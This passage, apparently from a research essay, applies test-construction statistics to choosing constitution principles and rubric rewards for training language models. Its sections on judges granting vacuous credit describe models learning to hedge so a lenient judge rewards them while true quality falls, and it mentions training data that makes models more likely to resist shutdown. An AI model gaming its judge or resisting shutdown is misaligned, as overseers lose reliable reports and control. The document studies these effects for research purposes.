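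Suppose that 80% of the German students and 40% of the Dutch students could pass such an item on language ability alone. If the political content raises the German pass rate to 95% and lowers the Dutch rate to 25%, the gap grows from 40 points to 70, so the item looks better even though it measures German less well.

Masters's earlier article, *Item discrimination* (1988), explains that this happens when the unwanted trait, such as test-taking experience, correlates positively with the wanted one. Scoring methods that give extra weight to highly discriminating items make the problem worse. An article on the education website Edutopia describes the same effect in American achievement tests, where questions linked to family income and status reliably spread out scores because income and status vary so much.

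For principles, length and refusal are the obvious unwanted traits. Suppose a principle's verdicts correlate at 0.5 with the score on all the other principles, which is high by the usual cut-offs. If the verdicts and the score each correlate at 0.7 with response length, the correlation that remains after controlling for length is

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.02

Response length accounts for almost all of the principle's discrimination. A developer can check for this by recomputing the discrimination statistic among responses of similar length, and again after removing refusals.

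De Jong inspected items at both extremes and found that, in another test, the item with the lowest discrimination used a recording in which the speaker contradicted himself. Masters also says that a typical cause of excessive discrimination is an item that summarises the rest of a survey, such as a final question beginning "Overall". In a constitution, the equivalent is probably an instruction to choose the better answer.

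### Items that agree too well

A test becomes more reliable as its items correlate more strongly, but past a certain point it becomes a worse measure of ability. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954, and *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces it to work from the 1940s. If every item had the same difficulty and correlated perfectly with the others, anyone who passed one would pass them all. A 100-item test would then have only two possible scores, 0 and 100, and would provide no more information than a single item.

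Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, calculated how strongly items can correlate with one another before validity, the correlation between score and true ability, starts to fall. For 100 items, that point is below 0.3. The figures below come from formulas in Lord's *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952), for items that half the people pass. They assume that ability follows a normal distribution and that nobody guesses.

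| Correlation between items | Reliability, 15 items | Validity, 15 items | Validity, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, a reply to Loevinger, Lord (1954) argued that people had greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in real tests. Part of the decline arises because an ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and the relation between score and ability curves more as the items agree more. With a measure that allows for curves, the paradox still occurs, but over a smaller range. Lord also thought that a single figure for a whole group mattered less than how well a test serves a particular decision. If the only decision is whether somebody is above or below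 one cut-off, strongly correlated items with their difficulty set at that level work very well.

Both points apply to principles. Fifteen principles that always led to the same verdict as one another could sort responses into only two groups. That might be enough for a prohibition with a clear threshold, but not for ranking answers from poor to excellent. In the table, validity for 15 items peaks at a correlation of about 0.4. At that correlation, two principles would lead to the same choice of response in about 70% of conversations. Most pairs of principles probably agree less often than that, so the paradox is mainly a risk for lists with several near-copies of one norm.

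### Rare but vital norms drop out

Removing items with weak statistics can also remove part of what the test was meant to cover. In *On the Sins of Short-Form Development*, Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000) criticised researchers for being too optimistic that a shortened questionnaire keeps the validity of the full one.

Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, showed how much content a test can lose. From 241 health questions, answered in part by 520 people, they had an algorithm build several 75-question tests, each with 15 questions in each of five areas. When the algorithm maximised internal consistency, 12 of the 15 questions on healthy behaviour were about nutrition, and three had the same answer, vitamin C. None dealt with hygiene or the effects of drugs. When it selected for broad coverage instead, the resulting test shared only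 five questions with the consistent one, although random selection would have given about 23.

Developers of standardised tests usually drop questions that 80% or more of students answer correctly, however important the content, according to the testing expert W. James Popham, cited in Gadfly on the Wall Blog's *Greater Test Scores Often Mean Less Authentic Learning* (2019).

The arithmetic leaves such items little chance. The upper-lower index compares the top and bottom 27% of scorers. As Tristan Lopez (1998), in *The Item Discrimination Index*, points out, an item with a pass rate p above 0.73 cannot have an index higher than

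(1 − p) / 0.27

Suppose a news organisation has a rule against revealing a confidential source, and 99% of a model's responses obey it. Even if every violation came from the worst 27% of responses, the rule's discrimination index would be only 0.037. Any principle that more than 94.6% of responses satisfy will score below 0.2, the usual cut-off for low discrimination. A selection procedure would therefore drop the rule because violations are rare, even if a single violation could put somebody in danger.

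A trial might not include any violations. If one response in 10,000 breaks the rule, a sample of 1,800 has an 84% chance of containing none.

Test constructors guard against this by deciding what a test must cover before they look at any statistics, then selecting items within each area. Steger and colleagues also had their algorithm optimise for both coverage and consistency. The resulting test met all but one of their targets, though most of its questions on healthy behaviour were still about nutrition. For a constitution, the safest approach is to exempt vital prohibitions from statistical selection. A developer who wants statistics on them could write prompts designed to make the model break them, which would lower the pass rate enough to measure discrimination.

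### The same item in a different sample

Discrimination also changes with the people who take the test. An item whose response curve has a = 1 and b = 0 has an upper-lower index of about 0.79 in a group whose abilities have a standard deviation of 2, but about 0.29 in a group with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the usual cut-offs, the item would be rated high in the first group and mediocre in the second, although its curve is the same in both. Tristan Lopez concludes that these values describe the sample rather than the item.

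A group's average ability matters too. Lord worked through a 100-item test given to two groups. Half of the first group passed each item, but only 14% of the less able second group did. Reliability was only slightly lower for the second group (0.91 versus 0.94), but the test was poor at distinguishing that group's weaker members.

Item response curves are one remedy, and another is to compute the statistics separately for each kind of test taker, because mixing groups can make an item appear to discriminate when it doesn't. Suppose a developer scores equal numbers of responses from two collections of conversations. In the first, 80% of responses satisfy a certain principle, and the average response satisfies 12 others. In the second, the figures are 40% and 7. Within each collection, satisfying the principle is unrelated to the number of others satisfied, which has a standard deviation of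 2. Pooling the collections still produces a correlation of 0.32, entirely because of the difference between them.

*C3AI* pooled conversations from collections about avoiding harm, being helpful and general use, so some of the links between its principles could be a result of the pooling. Computing the links within each collection would show how many remain.

### The best of many noisy estimates

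Luck inflates the highest discrimination estimates, and the effect can be large in a small sample. Suppose the true discriminations in a large pool of principles average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a developer keeps the tenth with the highest estimates. An estimated correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.91/√n, where n is the number of responses. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the results are:

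| Responses per estimate | Average estimate for the chosen principles | Their true average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Even with 100 responses, the chosen principles are better than average, so the selection is useful, but we shouldn't expect them to keep an average of 0.54. Test constructors avoid this mistake by estimating the statistics again in a fresh sample or by shrinking each estimate towards the overall average. With 100 responses, the right shrinkage here would be about 45%.

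Searching over whole sets is riskier because there are so many that some will look excellent by chance in any one collection of conversations. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, note that 10 items form 1,023 possible sets and 40 form more than a trillion. A developer can choose 15 of 58 principles in about 30 trillion ways.

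### Predicting discrimination from the text

A developer could skip the trial if a language model could predict from an item's text how well it would discriminate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, using 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. Trials with real students at four levels of proficiency had already measured each question's discrimination.

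They asked 42 models to predict these values, each under four prompts. One prompt gave the model no role, and the others told it to act as a test taker of low, medium or high proficiency. Across the 168 combinations of model and prompt, the median rank correlation with the true values, calculated within proficiency levels, was 0.012. Only 13 of the correlations were clearly above zero. The highest was 0.172 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.242), from GPT-5.5 acting as a low-proficiency test taker.

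That best result is the highest of many noisy estimates. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.034, so the highest of 168 independent results would be around 0.09 even if no model could predict discrimination at all. The 0.172 is therefore probably more than luck, but it probably overstates how well the same combination would do on new questions.

The study also shows why groups should be kept separate. Questions for less advanced students had higher average discrimination, 0.414 at the lowest level compared with 0.239 at the highest. A predictor that used only a question's level reached a correlation of 0.266 across all questions, but it could not rank questions within a level. Showing three of the models a few examples with their true values also raised their overall correlations but did not improve their rankings within levels.

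Having the models answer the questions worked better. The researchers treated each of the 168 combinations as a student, then correlated success on each question with success on the others at the same level. The resulting values had a correlation of 0.231 with human discrimination. Nearly all the signal came from differences between models, because telling a model to act as a weak or strong student hardly changed its accuracy. The results were too inaccurate to replace a trial with students, but could help find poor questions. Reviewing the lowest-ranked fifth would catch about 41% of the questions with a discrimination of 0.2 or less, twice as many as reviewing a random fifth.

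Chen and colleagues' results suggest that asking a model which principles in a constitution will discriminate is a poor substitute for applying the principles to real responses. This evidence is indirect, because they tested reading questions rather than norms.

### Clusters that come from wording

Questionnaires often mix statements such as "I feel exhausted by my studies" with reversed ones such as "I have plenty of energy for my studies", and researchers flip the scores on one kind before adding them up. Mixing them counteracts some people's habit of agreeing with everything, but that habit also makes statements worded in the same direction correlate more strongly.

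Suppose the habit causes a quarter as much variation in the answers as the trait does, and random error causes as much as the trait does. Two statements worded in the same direction will correlate at 0.56, and two worded in opposite directions at 0.33. A clustering method could easily report two traits, even though every statement measures the same one.

Zeng, Wen and Zhang (2020), in *How Does the Valence of Wording Affect Features of a Scale?*, gave 1,132 people four versions of a questionnaire about student burnout. The two versions that mixed positive and negative wording had lower internal consistency and appeared to measure more separate factors than the two that used only one kind. Vispoel, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error*, estimated that wording accounted for only 8.5% to 8.8% of the variation in total scores on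 a ten-item questionnaire that 1,796 students completed twice. But a model of the answers fitted much better once it included wording. For a single sitting, its fit rose from 0.829 to 0.966 on an index where 1 is perfect.

Deleting reversed items improves the statistics but can remove content. *Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory 'Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice' (KAP) Scale* reports four reversed items whose correlations with the rest of their scale ranged from 0.109 to 0.438, compared with 0.816 to 0.899 for the others. The researchers attributed the low correlations to the wording and dropped the four items, which removed the questions about the cost and inconvenience of environmentally friendly practice. Wording may not be the only cause, because a dental technician could easily support such practice and still find it expensive.

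Prohibitions and positive instructions in a constitution could form separate clusters for similar reasons, especially if the judge tends to answer yes. A developer could check by writing two norms in both forms and comparing the judge's verdicts. If the verdicts on "Do not misrepresent any perspective" match those on an unrelated prohibition more often than those on "Represent every perspective accurately", the clusters probably reflect wording. Using a statistical model with a separate term for wording, as Vispoel and colleagues did, would then be better than dropping all the prohibitions or all the positive instructions.

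### Agreement among items and prediction of an outcome

A set of items can agree well with one another and still predict little else. If each of n items correlates at ρ with an outside outcome and at r with every other item, and all vary equally, their total correlates with the outcome at

√n ρ / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

Five items that each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome give a total that correlates with it at 0.39 if the items correlate at 0.5 with each other, and at 0.50 if they correlate at 0.2 with each other. The total predicts better in the second case because items that overlap less each add more separate information.

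Smits and colleagues compared the two goals using ten questions about depression, answered by 242 patients who also had a diagnostic interview. They picked five questions to maximise internal consistency and five to maximise the correlation with the diagnosis.

| Goal of selection | Internal consistency | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Prediction | 0.63 | 0.40 |

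The two sets shared only one question. The predictive set included the question least correlated with the diagnosis, because it added information the others lacked. But the researchers chose and evaluated the questions on the same patients, so the 0.40 is probably too high. With 242 patients, the difference of 0.07 could also be partly due to chance.

In one reported case, consistency reduced what a questionnaire could detect. The developers of a set of depression questions left out physical symptoms such as loss of appetite because these didn't fit their statistical model. Older questionnaires based on expert knowledge were more sensitive to changes in patients' condition.

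For a constitution, the external outcome to predict is whether the model follows the principles after training. The graph method in *C3AI* selects principles that lead a judge to the same responses, which is a form of internal consistency. The method does not connect this agreement to what a model learns. To select principles that predict adherence, a developer would need adherence scores from earlier training runs and would have to check the selection on runs not used to make it.

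When a test developer needs both precise measurement and good prediction, Smits and colleagues suggest a battery of internally consistent tests that overlap little with one another. In a constitution, this would mean a few closely related principles for each norm and as little overlap as possible between norms.

### Measuring a trait and instilling a norm

All of these remedies make a test better at measuring something people already have. A vocabulary question should show how many words a person knows, and a good one leaves that knowledge mostly unchanged. Developers train on a principle to change the model, so a poor test item may be a good principle.

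Suppose students answer two questions before and after a course. The pass rate rises from 50% to 55% on the first and from 5% to 90% on the second. Before the course, the second question's upper-lower index could not have exceeded 0.05/0.27, or about 0.19, so a test constructor would probably have dropped it, even though it covers what the course taught best. Likewise, a principle that the starting model almost never follows might be the one most worth training on, if training can produce the behaviour. A principle that the model always follows may also be worth including if other training could erode the behaviour.

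Asking about the same thing five times in a test averages out careless answers, but putting five versions of a norm in a constitution gives that norm more of the training data, which a developer may or may not want.

Most item statistics also assume that one underlying trait causes the answers, which would make good items largely interchangeable. Steger and colleagues contrast this with formative models, in which the score is a combination of its parts and replacing one part changes what the score means. A constitution is closer to a formative model because one norm can't replace another.

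Psychologists have studied how much an item's results change when people change, which is closer to what developers need. In education, this is called instructional sensitivity. An article in the education magazine Kappan argues that there is essentially no evidence that standardised achievement tests can distinguish well-taught students from badly taught ones. Clinical questionnaires can have a similar weakness. *Indian scales and inventories* warns that item analysis may remove the items most sensitive to a patient's improvement, because it favours items that resemble one another.

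The equivalent for a principle is how much adherence changes when a developer trains on it, minus the change in a comparable run without it. Difficulty and discrimination are measured once, on the starting model, so two principles that match on both could still respond to training quite differently.

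## When a principle is a reward: why it must separate the model's own responses

When a judge model's pass-or-fail verdict on a principle is the reward, the pass rate directly affects how much the model can learn, because a group of rollouts that all pass or all fail provides no training signal. If each response to a prompt passes with probability p, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group get the same verdict is

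p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Pass rate | Variance, p(1 − p) | Groups of eight with identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 92% |

Low pass rates work the same way, so 0.05 gives the same figures as 0.95.

The average squared advantage in a group of eight responses is 7/8 of the reward variance. By that measure, a principle with a pass rate of 0.5 gives more than five times as much signal as one with a pass rate of 0.95. Versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation give the same total weight to every mixed group (one with both passes and failures). For those versions, the signal depends on the share of groups that are mixed, which is 99% at a pass rate of 0.5 and 34% at 0.95.

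A developer has to measure the pass rate separately for each prompt. Suppose a model always obeys the ABC's rule against misleading the audience when asked about sport and always breaks it when asked about a disputed election. With equal numbers of both questions, the overall pass rate is 0.5, which looks ideal, but all the responses to any one prompt get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the rule.

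Unanimous groups are common. *RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 combinations of a medical question and a criterion while training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight rollouts per question. All eight rollouts passed in 35.7% of combinations and all eight failed in 25.2%, so about 61% gave no signal. No single pass rate could produce both figures, so pass rates must have varied widely between combinations. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when a whole rubric stops giving a signal, it is almost always because every response satisfies every criterion. It is much rarer for every response to fail a whole rubric than to fail one criterion.

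These studies used criteria written for individual prompts, such as a requirement to ask for a patient's location. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats constitutions and prompt-specific rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. The same arithmetic applies to both, but general principles probably produce even more groups of responses that all get the same score, because they also apply to many prompts where almost no response would break them.

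### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Low reward variance slows learning even when no group of sampled responses all get the same reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for training with exact gradients, which amounts to unlimited rollouts. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the responses a model would give to one prompt, averaged over the training prompts. For a pass-or-fail principle, this is the average of p(1 − p).

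Their theorem says that, with other things equal, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

This lower bound doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its value. Raising the pass rate on every prompt from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the bound by 1.7, though the real slowdown could be larger. The gradient is small when all likely responses earn nearly the same reward, and the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly during training.

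Razin and colleagues also proved that even when a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, a model trained with it can improve arbitrarily slowly. A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, not on the size of the gap. The human agreement rate has the same limitation, since it doesn't measure how well the principle separates the responses the model is likely to give.

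To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with six reward models and used a separate, high-quality reward model in place of human judgement. The correlations below are between measurements made before training and the gains after one pass through the data.

| Measured before training | Gain in the training reward | Gain in simulated human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
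| Accuracy on the model's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

In this case, a measurement on the starting model did predict a training result, although for reward models rather than written principles. With only six reward models, the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlations for accuracy partly reflect the design, because the researchers built one of the six to be perfectly accurate with low variance.

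Variance depends on the model being trained as well as on the reward. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. Training with the highest-variance reward model always increased the reward it assigned the most, but that reward model was inaccurate, so the simulated human judgement did not improve correspondingly. A developer therefore cannot measure a principle's "trainability" on one model and apply the result to all others.

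### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani and colleagues built a training method, Rubric Response Theory, on the item response curves that psychologists use for test questions. The usual reward adds up the points for the criteria a response satisfies. Their method estimates the response's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts:

1. A network reads the prompt and a criterion and predicts the criterion's difficulty and discrimination.
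2. The model being trained writes eight responses, and a judge model gives each one a pass or fail on each criterion.
3. For each response, the method finds the quality value that best explains the verdicts, assuming beforehand that quality follows a normal distribution. This value is the reward.
4. GRPO updates the model, and the same verdicts update the network.

Suppose two criteria have equal points and a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of 0 and 2. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the rewards are:

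| Criteria passed | Share of points | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.52 |
| Only the easier one | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Only the harder one | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Both | 1 | 1.39 |

The two middle rows differ because Yazdani and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve. With the very similar logistic curve, they would tie. Surprising verdicts count most. For example, if the two criteria had difficulties of 0 and −2, failing only the very easy one (−2) would give −0.62, while failing only the harder one would give −0.43. This weighting could suit a norm that nearly every response obeys, such as protecting a confidential source. But like the usual item response models, the method assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality, which is doubtful for a constitution.

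The same curves can reduce the number of criteria the judge has to apply. The method estimates how much information each unjudged criterion would give about the current eight responses, has the judge apply the most informative one, and then updates the quality estimates. In a test, the judge could skip 21% of the criteria with this procedure, and 10% with random selection, while keeping a 0.95 correlation with the advantages from the full rubric. Choosing the criteria with the highest discrimination, as test constructors often do, skipped 13% and was no better than random on two of the four datasets. It works poorly here because it ignores whether a criterion's difficulty suits the responses.

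After training, Qwen3.5-4B satisfied an average share of criteria across four datasets that was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the standard points reward. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could account for some or all of the 1.7 points.

With its parameters frozen, the network beat the standard reward by 1.2 points when the judge applied every criterion. Judging only half the criteria removed nearly all of that gain, leaving the score within 0.1 points of the standard reward with full judging. Choosing the half at random lowered the score by 1.6 points instead of about 1.2, so careful selection added roughly 0.4 points to the trained model's score, again based on single runs.

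### What the text predicts, and for how long

The network could only partly predict a criterion's difficulty from its text. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48 with the difficulties observed in the models' responses, and allowing for noise in the observed values raised the highest figure only to 0.52. A developer could use such predictions to flag criteria that are probably too easy or too hard, but would still have to sample responses to find out which ones give a training signal.

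Discrimination added much less. When Yazdani and colleagues gave each criterion its own discrimination instead of fixing them all at 1, AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.871. AUC here is the chance that a passed verdict gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a failed one. But in that comparison, the verdict being predicted had also been used to estimate the response's quality. In a stricter test on two other models, which left that verdict out, letting discrimination vary raised AUC only from 0.794 to 0.795.

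A principle can separate a model's responses well and still have no discrimination in the psychologist's sense. Suppose half the rollouts on each prompt obey the ABC's rule, regardless of which other criteria they satisfy. The rule's item-rest correlation is then zero, so a test constructor would drop it, but as a reward on its own it would provide as much signal as any principle can. For this training route, developers should look first at how much the verdicts vary between responses to the same prompt.

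That variation changes as the model learns. If training raises a principle's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.95 on every prompt, the share of unanimous groups rises from under 1% to 66%, so the principle provides less signal as the model learns it. Yazdani and colleagues tested whether updating the network during training helped it predict pass rates at the next step. The average correlation was 0.579 with the original network and 0.596 with the updated one, so the original estimates go out of date but were still nearly as good. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra data rather than from tracking changes in the model. Models trained with the updated network satisfied 0.5 percentage points more of the criteria.

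Small samples can cause more error in pass rates than age does. For criteria with pass rates between 10% and 90%, pass rates from two separate sets of eight rollouts correlated at only about 0.71. In 26% to 32% of cases, most responses passed in one set and most failed in the other. Under the standard formula for combining repeated measurements, 48 rollouts should raise the reliability to about 0.94. Eight rollouts per prompt may be enough for a training step, but they are weak evidence for deciding whether to keep a principle.

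### Separating responses for the wrong reason

A criterion can also separate responses because the judge rewards the wrong thing. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion satisfied. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit.

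To measure the problem, they took 1,000 responses that had passed a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required. The judge GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited responses, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, the judges passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the pass rate by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements for GPT-4o-mini, and 25 points more for GPT-5.4-mini.

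Such mistakes can reverse the direction of training. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass, one of them undeservedly. That rollout has an advantage of +0.5, so training makes it more likely. With the correct verdict, its advantage would be −0.375 and training would make it less likely. When Fan and Yoon trained an eight-billion-parameter model on health questions, the training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. Vacuous credit occurred throughout, though other judging errors may also have contributed to the decline.

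The ABC's rule seems vulnerable to the same problem. An answer that leaves out an important press statement could add that "accounts of this event differ", and a lenient judge might accept this as fair treatment. If some rollouts include the phrase and others don't, the rule's scores will vary enough to train on, but the model will learn to hedge.

Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge score separately whether the response meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. Their full method raised accuracy on a medical benchmark by 6 to 20 points over training with an ordinary judge, but it has several other parts, so the contribution of this rule alone is unclear.

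Sometimes the judge applies a criterion correctly, but the criterion is flawed. Mahmoud and colleagues also distinguish the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A criterion based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Some rollouts would include such a list and others wouldn't, so the criterion could separate them perfectly while training the model to ignore context.

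Mehta and colleagues have criteria writers read several model responses and restate what the user wants before they write any criteria. The writers then edit a response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge marked the words "his heart" as a violation until the writer defined alliteration. Mehta and colleagues present these steps as design advice and don't compare models trained with and without them.

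*RuACT* directly measures the difference between separating responses and separating them correctly. It splits criteria that every rollout had passed into finer ones, then compares the resulting rewards with an independent judge's assessment of quality.

| Criteria used | Pairs given different rewards | Agreement with the quality judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matching finer criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
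| With shuffled finer criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled criteria separated the most pairs but agreed least with the quality judge, so a developer who selected criteria only for how well they separate responses would have picked the worst of the three.

### Criteria that every response passes or fails

Once every rollout passes a criterion, *RARE* (2026) replaces it with a new one that separates the current rollouts. This makes sense for a detail of good writing, but it is risky for a prohibition that other training could erode. If the prohibition stays in the reward and one rollout in eight breaks it, that rollout immediately gets a lower reward than it otherwise would. Keeping the prohibition adds little work beyond the judging. *RuACT* compromises by leaving half the weight on the original criterion and giving the other half to finer ones.

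Changing a criterion's weight alone can't restore its signal when every rollout gets the same verdict on it, because the criterion then adds the same amount to every rollout's reward, and this cancels out whatever the weight. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a criterion's importance from its current usefulness for training, and shifts training towards criteria the model can learn from now.

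A criterion that every rollout fails may be the one most worth teaching. Sampling more responses helps only a little. *RuACT* found that 64 further responses included a pass for just 21% of the criteria that all eight original rollouts had failed. With a pass rate of 1%, 64 responses would include a pass nearly half the time, so the typical rate for these criteria is probably lower.

Stating the criterion in the prompt helped far more. On 100 of these cases, it raised the untrained model's pass rate from 1.1% to 91.3%, compared with 3.4% under generic instructions. The model could already do what the criterion asked but almost never did so unprompted. The principle would therefore look hopeless if judged by its pass rate as a reward, even though its elicitation strength suggests that the model could learn it.

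Developers can create the missing signal by giving the model, or a copy of it, criteria that the model's responses fail. *RISE-RL* (2026) multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of rollouts that fail it, then gives the model the highest-ranking criteria as guidance. *RuACT* puts up to three criteria that no rollout passed into the prompt of a frozen copy of the model. If the copy's response earns a higher total reward than every ordinary rollout, training moves the model's token probabilities, computed without those criteria in its prompt, towards the copy's. *RuACT* checks total reward because a response can satisfy the stated criteria but do worse on others. Only 45% of the copy's responses passed this check.

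At the start of training, 931 criteria had no passing rollouts. After 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, the model satisfied 35.0% of them in at least one of eight unprompted responses, presumably helped by training on other criteria. With the full *RuACT* method, it satisfied 42.9%. The average gain was 5.5 points for criteria the starting model could satisfy when told to, and 1.1 points for the rest. Elicitation strength therefore gave some indication of which criteria this kind of training would help, although one success in eight attempts is a low standard for having learned a norm.

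## How to test a diagnostic, and how to curate with one

None of the studies described so far trained a model separately on each of many principles to see whether a diagnostic had ranked them correctly. Researchers could do this with small models. For each principle, they would compute the diagnostic on the starting model, train the model on that principle, and measure how much more its adherence rises than that of a control model trained on the same conversations without the principle. The correlation between the diagnostic and this difference, across principles, would show how well the diagnostic predicts the effect of training.

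### How many principles the test needs

The sample size is the number of principles, however many responses the researchers score for each. With n principles, a correlation r is significant at the usual 5% level if

|r| > t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For the ABC's nine principles, r must exceed about 0.67. For 30 principles, it must exceed about 0.36.

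For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation ρ, the study needs about

n = 3 + (2.80 / arctanh ρ)²

principles. That is 29 for a true correlation of 0.5, and 85 for 0.3. With nine principles, the chance of detecting a true 0.5 is only about 27%, and any result that did reach significance would overstate it.

Chance differences between training runs raise these numbers. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the diagnostic has no noise, and half the variation in adherence after a single run is noise:

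| Runs per principle | Reliability of adherence | Expected correlation | Principles needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 40 | 120 |

On a fixed budget, adding principles is therefore better than repeating runs. But researchers still need to repeat some runs with different random seeds to tell whether a weak correlation came from a poor diagnostic or from noisy training.

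Adherence should also be a continuous score, not just "learned" or "not learned". In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built small, ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. When they trained again on 540 of these datasets, only 66% passed the test for the intended side effect a second time. Yet the scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.96, and most of the datasets that failed had low scores in the first round.

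### What to fix in advance

Before training, the researchers should write down the diagnostic's exact formula, the conversations, the measure of adherence and the one correlation that will count as the main result. Someone who tries ten useless diagnostics has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant correlation.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a method for predicting the side effects of training on a dataset. They averaged the starting model's activations over the dataset, added that average to its activations on test questions, and took the resulting answers as the forecast. This needed only about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. But the forecast depends on how strongly one adds the average. They reported the best result from a range of strengths, whereas a developer has to choose the strength before knowing the answer. In one test,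 the predicted rate of naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader was 15.6% at strength 1, 17.6% at strength 2 and zero at strength 3, where the model's text broke down. The true rate after training was 98.4%. For New York City, the method predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%.

The judge that measures adherence should differ from the one used for the diagnostic, because a judge that applies a principle too leniently could inflate both scores. Ye and colleagues searched for their datasets with a cheap judge, then rescored 9,119 candidates with a stronger one that the search had not used. Only 72% passed, although the second check also required at least three responses that showed the behaviour.

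If the researchers adjust the formula, they should do so on one group of norms and test it on another, keeping near-copies of a norm in the same group. They should also test it on other models. In Ye and colleagues' collection, 72% of the datasets had the intended side effect in all five of the other models tried, but the figure was only 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict.

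### Baselines to beat

A useful diagnostic has to predict better than methods that cost almost nothing:

- Random selection shows what a developer would get with no diagnostic at all.
- Text length may account for part of the likelihood shift, and could also affect how a judge applies a principle.
- Existing adherence limits the possible gain, since a model that already follows a principle 95% of the time can improve by only five points.
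- A language model can read the principle and some of the training data, then forecast the result.

The gain is adherence after training minus adherence before, so any error in the earlier score creates a spurious negative correlation between existing adherence and the gain. Measuring existing adherence on one set of questions and the gain on another avoids this.

Ye and colleagues tested both people and models as forecasters. They showed 21 machine-learning researchers samples from 64 datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would induce. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets induced several of the behaviours. A forecaster who always answered that the trained model would be more likely to resist being shut down would have beaten the researchers, since 67% of the datasets had that effect.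 When only the behaviour that a dataset was built to induce counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently had some skill, and a diagnostic for principles should have to beat it.

The same study shows why the control runs matter, since training on ordinary data alone raised some of the behaviours above the starting model's rate. For a later release, Ye and colleagues trained 40 models on random samples of ordinary data and kept a dataset only if its effect was more than three standard deviations above the average for those models.

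### The record of transferability scores

Computer vision researchers have spent years on a similar problem, which is how to choose among many pretrained image models when fine-tuning for a new task. They try to predict the best starting model with a transferability score, without fine-tuning them all. Typically, they run each model on the new task's images and measure how well its internal representations separate the new classes.

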